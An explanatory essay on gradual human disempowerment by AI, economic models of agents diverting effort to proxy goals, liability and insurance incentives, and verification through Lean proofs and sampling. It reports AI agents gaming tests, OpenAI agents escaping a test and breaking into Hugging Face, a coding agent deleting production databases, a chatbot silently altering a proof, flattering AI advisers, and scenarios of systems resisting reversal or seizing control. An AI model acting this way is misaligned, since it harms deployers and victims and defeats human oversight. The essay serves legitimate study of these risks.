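"Gradual Disempowerment" argues that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, but more because these institutions have always needed people. About 60% of American GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably content, and even a dictator needs police who will follow orders. Harmful ideologies used to have a limit too, because they tended to die out along with the communities they ruined.

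If machines do the work, institutions can neglect people with little harm to themselves. Firms that insist on human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and armies face the same pressure. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens. Kulveit made the same comparison in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), adding that such states tend to be authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, which suggests that the institutions a state has when oil revenue begins matter a great deal.

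A remedy in one area can cause problems in another. If people lose their wages, the state can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. But citizens who once funded the state would then depend on its payments, and would have less bargaining power if it began to ignore them.

Checking each action would not catch this kind of loss. A bank might replace its loan officers with software that makes better decisions, and an auditor could confirm that every loan was sound. The change that worries Kulveit and colleagues appears only when thousands of organisations have done the same. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, therefore recommend tracking how much of the decision-making people still do. In an interview reprinted by Homeland Security Newswire, Boudreaux called "agenda control" the subtlest of their three mechanisms. If software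 cuts 40 bids for a new bridge to three, a town council can choose freely among those three without ever learning about the other 37.

*Gradual Disempowerment* says little about the period when people and AI still work together. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, suggests that people working with AI assistants will displace people who work alone before agents displace both. If the assisted workers win because they are faster, even though their output reflects human values less well, the drift toward loss of control could begin while a person is still nominally in charge of every task.

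### Slow damage and sudden collapse

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential. A decisive catastrophe is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms weaken a society's ability to recover until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived.

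A town's electricity supply works in a similar way. If the town has ten generators and needs eight, the lights stay on after the first two failures, and residents may never hear of them. The third failure is no bigger, but it causes a blackout. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, set in 2040, the failing parts include public trust, digital security and employment, and each failure makes the others worse. For example, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance.

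This explains why gradual losses could end in a crash, which the economic model did not. It does not show that society is near such a threshold, and Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would calculate one. Kulveit's account is also gradual, but in it the economy might keep growing throughout, whereas Kasirzadeh's ends in a collapse that everybody would see.

### Whether people would notice and resist

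That growth is the usual answer to the objection that people would stop the process once their living standards fell. Christiano expects people to get richer for a while, and Kulveit and colleagues describe a "relative disempowerment" in which people live well but decide less and less. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) adds that visible crises absorb governments' attention, so ministers rescue a collapsing industry and ignore the slow decline of human work in all the others.

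Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and Kasirzadeh include only the feedback that makes matters worse. The societies they describe barely resist as they move towards disaster, although there are many real examples of resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded rules on the use of AI in 2023. Jedlička also doubts that Europe, China and the United States would all follow the same course, given how differently they govern technology.

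The historical cases support his argument less than they seem to, since he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues would add that AI could help a state predict and suppress protests, and that countries which hold back would fall behind. But those countries might not fall behind. If unchecked agents make serious hidden mistakes, these would also harm the country that relies on the agents, and a more careful rival could do better.

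### Whether better AI would repair the measures

Carl Shulman, commenting on Christiano's post in 2019, thought the slow failure was unstable. He expected people with fairly well-behaved AI to use it to build better-behaved AI and to undo earlier damage, such as feeds that maximise clicks. If they had already lost the power to do that, he expected them to lose nearly all control soon afterwards. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on Kulveit's paper, similarly argues that millions of fast AI researchers would have years to work on the problem during the slow decline.

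Christiano agreed with more of this than readers of his post might think. His median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and he was describing what failure would look like. He also accepted that the slow stage might last only about a year before machines took over by force.

It is still disputed whether AI can help as much with goals that are hard to measure as with those that are easy to measure. Better behaviour in AI is itself hard to measure. Researchers who ask an AI for a safer successor need a way to tell whether they have got one, and if their test is a poor proxy, the successor could pass without being safer, as with the railway's clean samples.

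### What would make the loss permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. Depending on machines does not by itself meet the second condition, because a society that hands over decisions can in principle take them back.

Several things could make going back harder. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that once people's skills have faded, nobody may be able to fix an automated system when it fails. On the podcast AXRP in 2021, Christiano argued that the systems doing most of the world's work would by then oppose reversing the change and be strong enough to prevent it. Lost skills are a serious but temporary obstacle, because people can relearn them. The obstacle Christiano describes is permanent only if the systems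 do resist.

People might also keep a good deal of power through what they own. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that if machines earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If machines do earn wages, governments can tax them. The likely result would be extreme inequality between people, which the notes rate as about ten times more likely than everyone being disempowered by AI that does what its owners want. The notes add that owners could eventually lose power too, if they came to prefer AI advisers that flatter them and play down distant risks.

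Whether the loss of control is permanent seems to depend mostly on who controls the police and the army. As long as human soldiers can refuse orders, a population that wants to regain control of its decisions has a chance of doing so. Once machines do the enforcing, it may have no chance, and the gradual loss of control has become something close to the sudden takeover scenario that Christiano set out to replace.

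Moon and Boudreaux suggest that organisations check well before that point whether they could still return decisions to people. The railway could switch off its agent for a week and see whether staff can still decide refund claims.

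## The case that prices, liability and insurance keep the risk down

A railway also has a commercial reason to watch its agent, because bad decisions cost money. Some economists and computer scientists think that commercial pressures like this will keep unchecked automation within limits. A firm loses profit if its agent wastes resources, and it may have to pay damages if the agent harms somebody. How well this works depends on whether the firm that decides how much to check also bears the costs.

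### How scarcity restrains an agent

In November 2026, Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, published a detailed model of how prices act as a restraint. In the model, each firm has an AI agent with a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent splits this capacity between useful work and a task that nobody authorised, such as passing a performance test without writing the software the firm needs. Pinter calls the unauthorised use diversion.

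The agent values its firm's profit as well as its score on the proxy. It chooses the split that maximises

share of profit the firm expects to keep × profit from useful work + proxy score

The share is 1 unless a disaster could destroy the firm's income. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so the agent diverts capacity until the gain in proxy score from one more unit would equal the loss in expected profit.

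In Pinter's main illustration, the agent divides a capacity of 1 between useful work, a, and diversion, b. One more unit of useful work adds 0.2 / a^0.8 to profit, and one more unit of diversion adds 0.023 / (0.1 + b) to the proxy score. When the agent diverts nothing, these gains are 0.20 and 0.23, so some diversion is worthwhile. The agent stops after diverting 1.4% of its capacity, when both gains are about 0.202.

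Useful work becomes more valuable as agents do less of it. If agents everywhere diverted half their capacity, one more unit of useful work would add 74% more profit than it does when nobody diverts. Part of this increase comes from wages, because firms with less useful AI need fewer engineers, and the resulting fall in engineers' pay makes the remaining AI work more profitable. But the increase would be 59% even if wages stayed the same, because useful AI work is worth more to a firm that has little of it. Market prices therefore add only modestly to the restraint on diversion that already exists inside each firm.

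The restraint works only if the agent values profit. An agent that cared only about its test score would divert everything, however valuable useful work became. Pinter suggests that an agent might value profit because revenue pays for its computing budget, which is possible but unproven.

The model also leaves out hidden mistakes that accumulate, like the railway's 3,600 wrong refunds. Owners in the model know what their agents want and can predict what they will do, but can't force them to do otherwise. A failed attempt to fix a bug doesn't count as diversion, because the agent was trying to do useful work. The model is therefore about agents that pursue proxies.

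### How a shared risk weakens the restraint

Pinter then adds a disaster that can hit every firm at once. Diversion at one firm can harm others, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In the illustration,

chance of a common loss = 1 − e^(−5 × total diversion)

and the loss destroys 99% of output. These numbers are extreme, but they make the mechanism easy to see.

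The disaster would wipe out the firm's profit without touching the agent's proxy score, since an agent gets credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses its income tomorrow. When disaster becomes more likely, useful work is worth less to the agent, so it diverts more, which makes disaster more likely again. Expectations can then fulfil themselves. Three levels of diversion are possible in which agents' choices produce exactly the risk they expected:

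| Outcome | Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of the common loss | Income people expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low diversion | 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 86% |
| Middle | 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 18% |
| High diversion | 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 2% |

The middle outcome is unstable. If agents expect slightly more than 35%, they divert more than they expected, and if they keep revising their expectations, they end up at 87%. If they expect slightly less, they end up at 3%. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would move between these outcomes.

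The possible outcomes depend on the strength of the agent's interest in the proxy, which is 0.023 in the illustration. Below about 0.017, agents divert nothing, so an agent can have the wrong goal and never act on it. Between about 0.017 and 0.027, both low and high diversion are possible. Above that range, only high diversion is possible. A small change in how developers train agents could therefore have a large effect, but only if the economy is already close to a threshold. If the disaster reduced the proxy score as much as it reduced profit, the feedback would disappear.

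Firms also decide how much computing capacity to install. Each treats wages and the risk of disaster as fixed, although both rise when all firms expand. In one numerical example, firms install 1 unit when 0.86 would be best for people. This result can change when there is more than one industry. If makers of electronic devices install more AI, software becomes relatively scarce and its price rises, which can draw software agents back to useful work. A small tax on AI capacity raises welfare in one sector of Pinter's example and lowers it in the other.

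Losses may also make an economy safer for a while. In a version of the model that runs over time, a loss of 20% of income leaves people with less money to invest in AI. The chance of another loss falls from 4.9% to 3.0%, then rises again as they rebuild.

### Whether firms buy enough checking

Owners in the model can pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make it harder for an agent to get credit for bad code. With capacity fixed, more verification reduces diversion, but people can still end up worse off. If one firm checks more, its agent does more useful work and its profit rises. But if all firms check more, they all want more engineers, so wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable, and the agents go part of the way back to pursuing the proxy. Each owner ignores this effect and so overestimates what checking will achieve. Without a common risk, owners would spend slightly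 too much on verification. With a common risk, extra checking also makes disaster less likely, so its overall effect could be good or bad.

Pinter proves that people gain when every firm moves a little money from computing capacity to verification, provided that firms start from their own most profitable choice and the feedback from shared risk isn't too strong. In Pinter's example, firms install about 1.20 units of capacity, and agents divert 0.44 of them. If every firm gives up a little capacity and spends the savings on verification, diversion falls by about as much as capacity does. Spending and useful output therefore stay about the same while the risk falls.

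Catalini and colleagues reach a more definite conclusion, that firms always check too little when they bear only part of the loss. In their account, one firm's checking also helps others by creating precedents, tools and safety knowledge. A deployer keeps paying for checks until

cost of one more unit of checking = share of the loss it bears × loss prevented across the economy

If another hour of checking would prevent £100 of losses and the deployer bears 30% of them, the deployer will pay at most £30 for that hour. Making it liable for all its own mistakes might not raise its share to 100%, because it would still gain nothing when its methods save a competitor from an error.

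The two models differ mainly because wages respond to checking in Pinter's model but not in Catalini and colleagues'. In the latter, one firm's checking therefore affects other firms only by benefiting them. If wages didn't respond in Pinter's model either, his owners would also check too little whenever there was a common risk. The wage effect is a weak reason to expect too much checking in practice, because it relies on an agent that weighs the cost of labour when deciding whether to game a test. There's little reason to expect software that processes refunds to do this.

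Pinter has no measurements of how much capacity real agents divert, so the most important values come from AI models. Versions of Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok each estimated them three times for an imaginary population of 10,000 software firms over one year. With their central estimates, agents divert between 1.0% and 6.6% of capacity, the chance of a common loss is between 0.1% and 1.3%, and high diversion is not a possible equilibrium. The shared risk adds at most 0.13 percentage points to diversion.

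The AI models also supplied 36 scenarios, and two were less reassuring, with implied chances of a common loss of about 68% and 83%. Pinter could also build a case with three equilibria from values within one model's stated ranges, though no AI model proposed that combination. These results tell us little about real firms, because low diversion was largely an input to the exercise, as Pinter acknowledges, and the AI models learned from much the same text, so their twelve opinions aren't independent.

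### Institutions that slow risky deployment

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a less formal argument by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, distinguishes between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and changing how organisations work. The last step is usually the slowest. Factory owners took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

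Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same with AI, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. A model can do well on a test and still be too unreliable for a hospital or a bank, and an agent that people can't control will often make too many mistakes to be worth using. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect organisations to hold such systems back or surround them with checks, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI. In a September 2025 guide to their argument, they added that user counts exaggerate adoption, since many people use AI only lightly.

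Self-driving cars fit this account well. Uber and Cruise both gave up their robotaxi programmes after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo continued. But people notice a car crash within minutes. The argument is weaker for errors that take a long time to show up, because a firm can't react to unreliability it hasn't noticed.

Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold a tool to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals already had it by 2021, when outside researchers found that it missed two thirds of cases at one large American hospital system. Narayanan and Kapoor use the case to explain why medicine adopts such tools cautiously, but it partly weakens their argument, because hospitals didn't wait for somebody to check the tool. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that governments have to step in where firms don't bear the costs of harm,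 so it matters how far liability extends.

### What the law makes firms pay for

Liability affects how much a firm will spend on checking. At the railway from the first section, 2% of decisions were wrong and each wrong decision cost £50, so an unchecked decision caused an average loss of £1. If the railway bears that loss, a check that catches every error is worth up to £1 to it. If passengers bear nine tenths of the loss, the check is worth only 10p to the railway.

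Catalini and colleagues expect hidden losses, but they also think that companies facing real liability would compete by guaranteeing results, and that the best experts might gather in a few firms rich enough to offer such guarantees. Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, a talk for a Californian senator's town hall, argued that liability for unchecked output would make safety a competitive advantage.

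Deployers sometimes pay for their AI's mistakes. *The coverage gap*, in the newsletter aicentral, gives the example of Air Canada, which had to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had invented. Courts have also fined lawyers who filed citations invented by AI. Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (2026) reports the broker Gallagher Re's finding that firms using other companies' AI tools carry most of the risk. Carrying that risk should encourage these firms to check what the tools do.

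American lawsuits over generative AI, which produces text, images or code, grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, but from a low base to a total of only about 700. According to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), most AI cases have concerned matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and what companies tell their shareholders. Few resemble a dispute over a wrong refund or a bad pension forecast, so the growth in lawsuits is weak evidence of whether deployers pay for unchecked work.

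The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless, and courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. These rules should encourage AI developers to test their systems.

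The directive covers fewer of the errors discussed here than one might expect. It applies to death, injury, and damage to private property or data, but not to a purely financial loss such as a refused refund. Only individuals can claim, so it doesn't help a company whose agent corrupts its accounts. It also applies mainly to manufacturers, whereas the railway is a deployer. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to sue careless deployers as well, but has withdrawn it, according to the references in *Insuring the Fallback* (2026).

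Audits could find problems without waiting for a victim to sue. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first American state law to require annual independent audits of the largest AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits don't start until 2028. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported. Both arrangements cover major AI companies but not the many organisations that use their models, so an audit of OpenAI, for example, wouldn't reveal whether a railway had checked its refunds.

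### Insurers as inspectors

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare disaster into a yearly premium, which the insurer lowers for customers who take precautions. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives several precedents. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes still shape American building rules. Car insurers have paid for crash-test research for decades.

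Many insurers have so far prepared to stop covering AI risks. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policies for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a firm's general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, a large insurer, wrote an "absolute" exclusion that rules out claims over almost any use of AI under policies that protect directors and professionals. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026 and that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

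An insurer that asks for permission to exclude AI won't necessarily do so. AIG told a regulator that it had no plans to use its exclusions, according to aicentral. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the standard exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Insurers also have commercial reasons not to exclude AI. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has said it will advise clients to go elsewhere if an insurer does, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

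Most insurance cover for AI risk is currently accidental. The same article cites an estimate by the broker Aon that over 90% of the AI risk insurers cover falls under policies that neither include nor exclude it. This is probably the worst arrangement for encouraging checks, because the insurer pays for mistakes but doesn't charge careless customers more. Excluding AI risk would put the loss back on the deployer, giving a firm with enough money to cover it a stronger reason to check. But the insurer would no longer act as an inspector, and victims of a firm that couldn't cover the loss might get nothing.

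A small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI comes closer to the theory. The reinsurer Munich Re evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring it, and underwriters at Beazley ask how customers govern their AI before offering cover. Insurers often set terms by simulating how frequently a system makes mistakes, which amounts to an audit. Demand seems strong. In a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than 90% of businesses said they needed cover for AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more for it.

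But CSIS puts the highest coverage limits at only $25–50 million per customer. Insurers often can't see which models a customer runs or whether the safeguards it describes exist, so they struggle to charge careful firms less. They also fear many claims at once. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of claims from a fault in one widely used model.

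Existing insurance policies fit AI agents badly. In April 2026, a coding agent using valid credentials deleted the production databases of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) points out that cyber insurance usually assumes an intruder, and there wasn't one in this case. Some cyber insurers now explicitly cover AI failures, but a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for them.

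*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, explains that the victim's cyber policy may pay for an attack by another company's agent, like the one on Hugging Face, while the agent's operator may struggle to claim on its own policy. The operator then pays only if the victim or its insurer recovers the money from it.

David Sacks, a member of the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurance could strengthen the voluntary accord. If staff reported a safety problem internally, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny cover to the company's directors. That would give directors a personal reason to fix the problem, though it could also lead them to discourage such reports.

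### Losses that escape

Liability and insurance work best when a victim notices the harm soon, can trace it to a firm, and loses enough to make a claim worthwhile. Air Canada's passenger met all three conditions, but the losses that worry Catalini and colleagues often fail to meet at least one.

Delay weakens the incentive to check. At an interest rate of 5%, a £50 loss that falls due in 20 years is worth only about £19 today, and the managers who decided against checking may have left by then. Legal deadlines can remove whatever incentive remains. The EU directive generally ends a manufacturer's liability after 10 years, or 25 for injuries that are slow to appear. Both limits are too short for a fifty-year pension forecast, and the directive doesn't cover financial losses anyway. People harmed by past failures of checking have also sometimes waited decades for compensation.

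A firm also pays little for harm spread over many people if few of them claim. If only one wronged passenger in ten claims, the railway pays an average of £5 for each £50 error. Regulators and group lawsuits can combine small claims, but only after somebody notices the pattern. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for agents, adds that customers can demand safeguards only from firms they choose to deal with. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle never had that choice. Customers who do choose a firm may still avoid close checks, because these cost money and slow down business.

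Liability doesn't fully cover very large losses because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 million runs a 1% risk each year of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million a year, but the company's expected loss is only $100,000, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Insurance of $50 million would make the company pay for at least half of the expected damage, but only if it has to buy the insurance. *Three Ceilings* (2026), a paper on markets for expert services, also treats solvency as a limit on what a promise to pay damages can achieve.

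The largest AI companies can pay more than a small deployer, but their insurance is also limited. CSIS reports that OpenAI's cover stops at roughly $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own funds. George Lewin-Smith, whose company Testudo insures AI risks, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies can't get the billions of dollars of cover they would like to buy.

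CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal scheme for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers can't absorb, modelled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents. Under that act, reactor operators jointly pay for damage beyond their private insurance, up to a limit, and Congress decides what happens after that. A similar scheme for AI would protect victims, but if public money paid for it, it could weaken deployers' reason to check their AI systems' actions, unless the government charged for the protection or attached conditions. CSIS also proposes that governments license independent organisations to inspect firms' AI systems, so that insurers could know which safeguards a customer actually has.

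## The case that checking becomes cheap as well

In the model by Catalini and colleagues, more computing power makes work cheaper but doesn't change the cost of checking it. A more hopeful view is that computing power cuts both costs, because machines can also do the checking. Deployers would then need less pressure from courts and insurers to check. At the railway, a check that costs a penny pays for itself even if passengers bear nine tenths of the loss from wrong decisions.

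### Results that are easier to check than to find

A sudoku may take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a completed grid in a minute or two. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this difference the asymmetry of verification. He thinks it largely determines which tasks AI will master. Developers train models partly by having them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that pass a check, so a model can practise any task that has a good check.

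*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Wei's post, lists Wei's conditions for easy checking. The task must have an objectively right answer, one check must take only seconds, and a computer must be able to run many checks at once. The result must also track real quality closely and rank answers from worse to better. People can sometimes create these conditions, for example by writing a thorough set of tests for a program. They do the hard work once, and each later check takes almost no effort.

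If Wei is right, the measurability gap may stay small. Machines would become good mainly at tasks that somebody can check, because training them requires a check, and that check would still be available after deployment.

Wei accepts that checking is sometimes harder than producing. Checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a scientist can propose in a minute a hypothesis that takes years to test. One of his examples of easy checking is a site like Instagram, which may take a team years to build but which anyone can try out in a few minutes. Clicking around can show that photos load, but not whether the site reveals its users' passwords when somebody uploads a file with an unusual name. A few inputs are enough to show that a program can work, but showing that nothing will make it fail requires covering every input, including the ones an attacker would choose.

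Wei's argument implies that some test exists for whatever AI learns to do, but not that the test captures what people want. Checking for that is much harder in some cases than in others, even within one subject. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) observes that some checks are quick and bounded, while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, but needs to know how to write equations that describe an epidemic to check whether a given set does so sensibly.

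### How a proof checker works

Mathematics has the best checks, because a computer can confirm every step of a proof. The most widely used tool for AI-written proofs is Lean, a programming language in which people or machines write proofs in full.

Suppose someone wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is always even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. So the proof starts with a = m + m and b = n + n, and has to supply a number r for which a + b = r + r. The author chooses r = m + n, then has to show that (m + m) + (n + n) equals (m + n) + (m + n). To do this, the author cites the rules that let us add numbers in any order and grouping. A small program called the kernel checks that each cited rule fits the expression it is supposed to change, and rejects the proof if one doesn't. It would reject a proof that used r = m × n, for instance, because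 no valid rules turn (m + m) + (n + n) into (m × n) + (m × n).

The kernel's check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works, or on whether a professor wrote it or a machine guessed it at random. This makes the method well suited to AI, since people only have to trust the kernel, which is short.

In November 2026 the method was used on a proof that no person could have checked. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He released the proof on 20 November as about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours a day, would take 16 years. The communities that maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day.

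Their joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026), describes four checks. Experts vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was the statement in Mathlib, not an easier one that resembled it. Several proof checkers accepted the proof, including some written by outsiders in other programming languages. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they depend on no other unproved assumptions.

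Several checkers are necessary because a kernel can have bugs of its own. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. Using several checkers therefore guards against accidental errors, but an attacker can exploit a different bug in each one. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar found a flaw that let a malicious program make Lean's kernel accept any theorem, even a false one. A separate checker, nanoda, did not have the flaw, but Lean's release notes (2026) describe how Kumar wrote a false proof that passed both by exploiting the flaw in the kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda.

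Lean's developers fixed the kernel in the same month. Two of the checkers used on the Riemann proof each come with a mathematical proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided standard set theory is consistent.

### What people still have to judge

A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but people still have to decide whether the definitions mean what they intended. For the Riemann hypothesis, this is far less work than reading the proof, because the formal statement takes only a few lines, though these depend on definitions elsewhere in Mathlib. It also helped that Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had published the statement the year before, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have changed it to suit the proof.

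Trouble is more likely when an AI system writes both an argument in ordinary language and the Lean code meant to confirm it. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and published a paper along with Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the two and found that they contain different arguments. In one place the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. In another, both the bound and the method of reaching it differ.

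A simpler example from the same authors shows how this can happen. They gave a chatbot a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a bad proof, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 instead of 1 at x = 0. The chatbot used the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. Anyone who took that as a check of the original argument would have trusted a proof with a mistake in it.

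Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no computer program can translate every mathematical text faithfully, because resolving all the possible ambiguities is harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their theorem covers every possible text, so it doesn't rule out good translations of most real papers. The mismatch also doesn't overturn the Navier–Stokes result. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

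Knowing that a theorem is true is also different from understanding it. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard says that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding out of the 166-page Navier–Stokes paper. Alpöge says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he released his argument before mastering the mathematics around it. This is a loss for mathematicians, who want ideas they can use elsewhere. It may not matter much to a deployer, such as a railway that could prove its refunds correct, even if the proof offered little insight.

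Even when a checker exists, much of the work may not go through it. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written largely by an AI model. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them a day later, because a wrong sign in one had invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two had borrowed from it. OpenAI revised 14 more. Only about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and Sutherland was worried about the rest. So even in the field where checks are best and take the least effort, a company released most of its results without them. Mathematicians did find the sign error within a day, but they were reading closely and had good reason to look for mistakes.

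### From theorems to software

Lean's makers originally wanted to verify software, and programs are in some ways well suited to proof. Lean's website describes how Amazon's cloud business uses the method on Cedar, a language for rules about who may open which files. Engineers write a model of Cedar in Lean and prove that the model is secure. They then test the real program, which the proof doesn't cover, by giving it and the model the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Mehta mentions in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that chip designers also use formal verification, and that French researchers have used it to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits.

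The benefits software resembles the railway's case. If the rule is that passengers get a full refund for a delay of 60 minutes or more, a programmer could prove that the refund software follows it for every possible delay. The proof would not show whether the station clock was right. If someone had typed "more than 60" when writing the rule in Lean, the proof would hold for software that refuses everyone whose train was exactly an hour late. Many railways also have rules about "reasonable" expenses, which nobody has been able to express as a formula.

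A recent project, lean-zip, shows both the power and the limits of this method. It is a version of zlib, a widely used file compression program, written in Lean together with proofs about what it does. One of the main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than a gigabyte gives back the original. That theorem alone would also hold for a program that left every file unchanged, so specifications need to be read carefully. An AI agent then ran 105 million test inputs through the verified program over a weekend. It found no memory faults in the proved code, but it found a way to make the program stop responding, because nobody had written a requirement against that. It also found a serious bug in the C++ software that runs all Lean programs.

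That record is impressive for the part the proofs covered. It is also what one would expect if errors survive wherever no one has specified exactly what should happen.

The method does get cheaper with more computing power, contrary to the assumption in the economic model. The start-up Axiom Math had AI agents translate the Stacks Project, a reference work of 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. That is about 2,100 lines per page, too many to write by hand. If the same happens with software, the gap between what machines can do and what people can feasibly check could close for tasks with exact requirements. Writing those requirements would then be the main expense.

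### Checking a sample

Most office work has no exact requirements, but deployers can estimate how often it goes wrong by checking a random sample. If one decision in a thousand is wrong, a single random check has a 0.999 chance of finding no error, and the chance that 3,000 checks all find none is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. So if reviewers check 3,000 random decisions and find no errors, the deployer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%.

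The number of checks needed hardly depends on the number of decisions. At £5 a check, the sample of 3,000 costs £15,000, which is 1.5p per decision for a million decisions and 0.15p for ten million. The railway's reviewers, who manage 100 checks a day, would finish in a month.

Sampling weakens the argument that human oversight must fail as the volume of machine work grows. With 3,000 checks on ten million decisions, the railway would know its error rate about as well as it did when it decided far fewer claims, even though the verified share is only 0.03%, which looks like a collapse of oversight in the models by Catalini and Gan. But a sample can't correct the errors outside it. An error rate of 0.1% still means up to 10,000 wrong decisions among the ten million, and the statistics don't help the passengers affected. Managers can use sampling to decide whether to keep using the agent and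 to estimate roughly how much money to set aside for its mistakes.

Sampling also depends on reviewers who can recognise an error. If they can spot only half of the wrong decisions, a sample of 3,000 with no errors found shows that the true error rate is below 0.2%. If they can't spot any, it shows nothing about the error rate. Sampling doesn't help with the fifty-year pension forecast, because an actuary would still have to wait for the outcome of every forecast in the sample.

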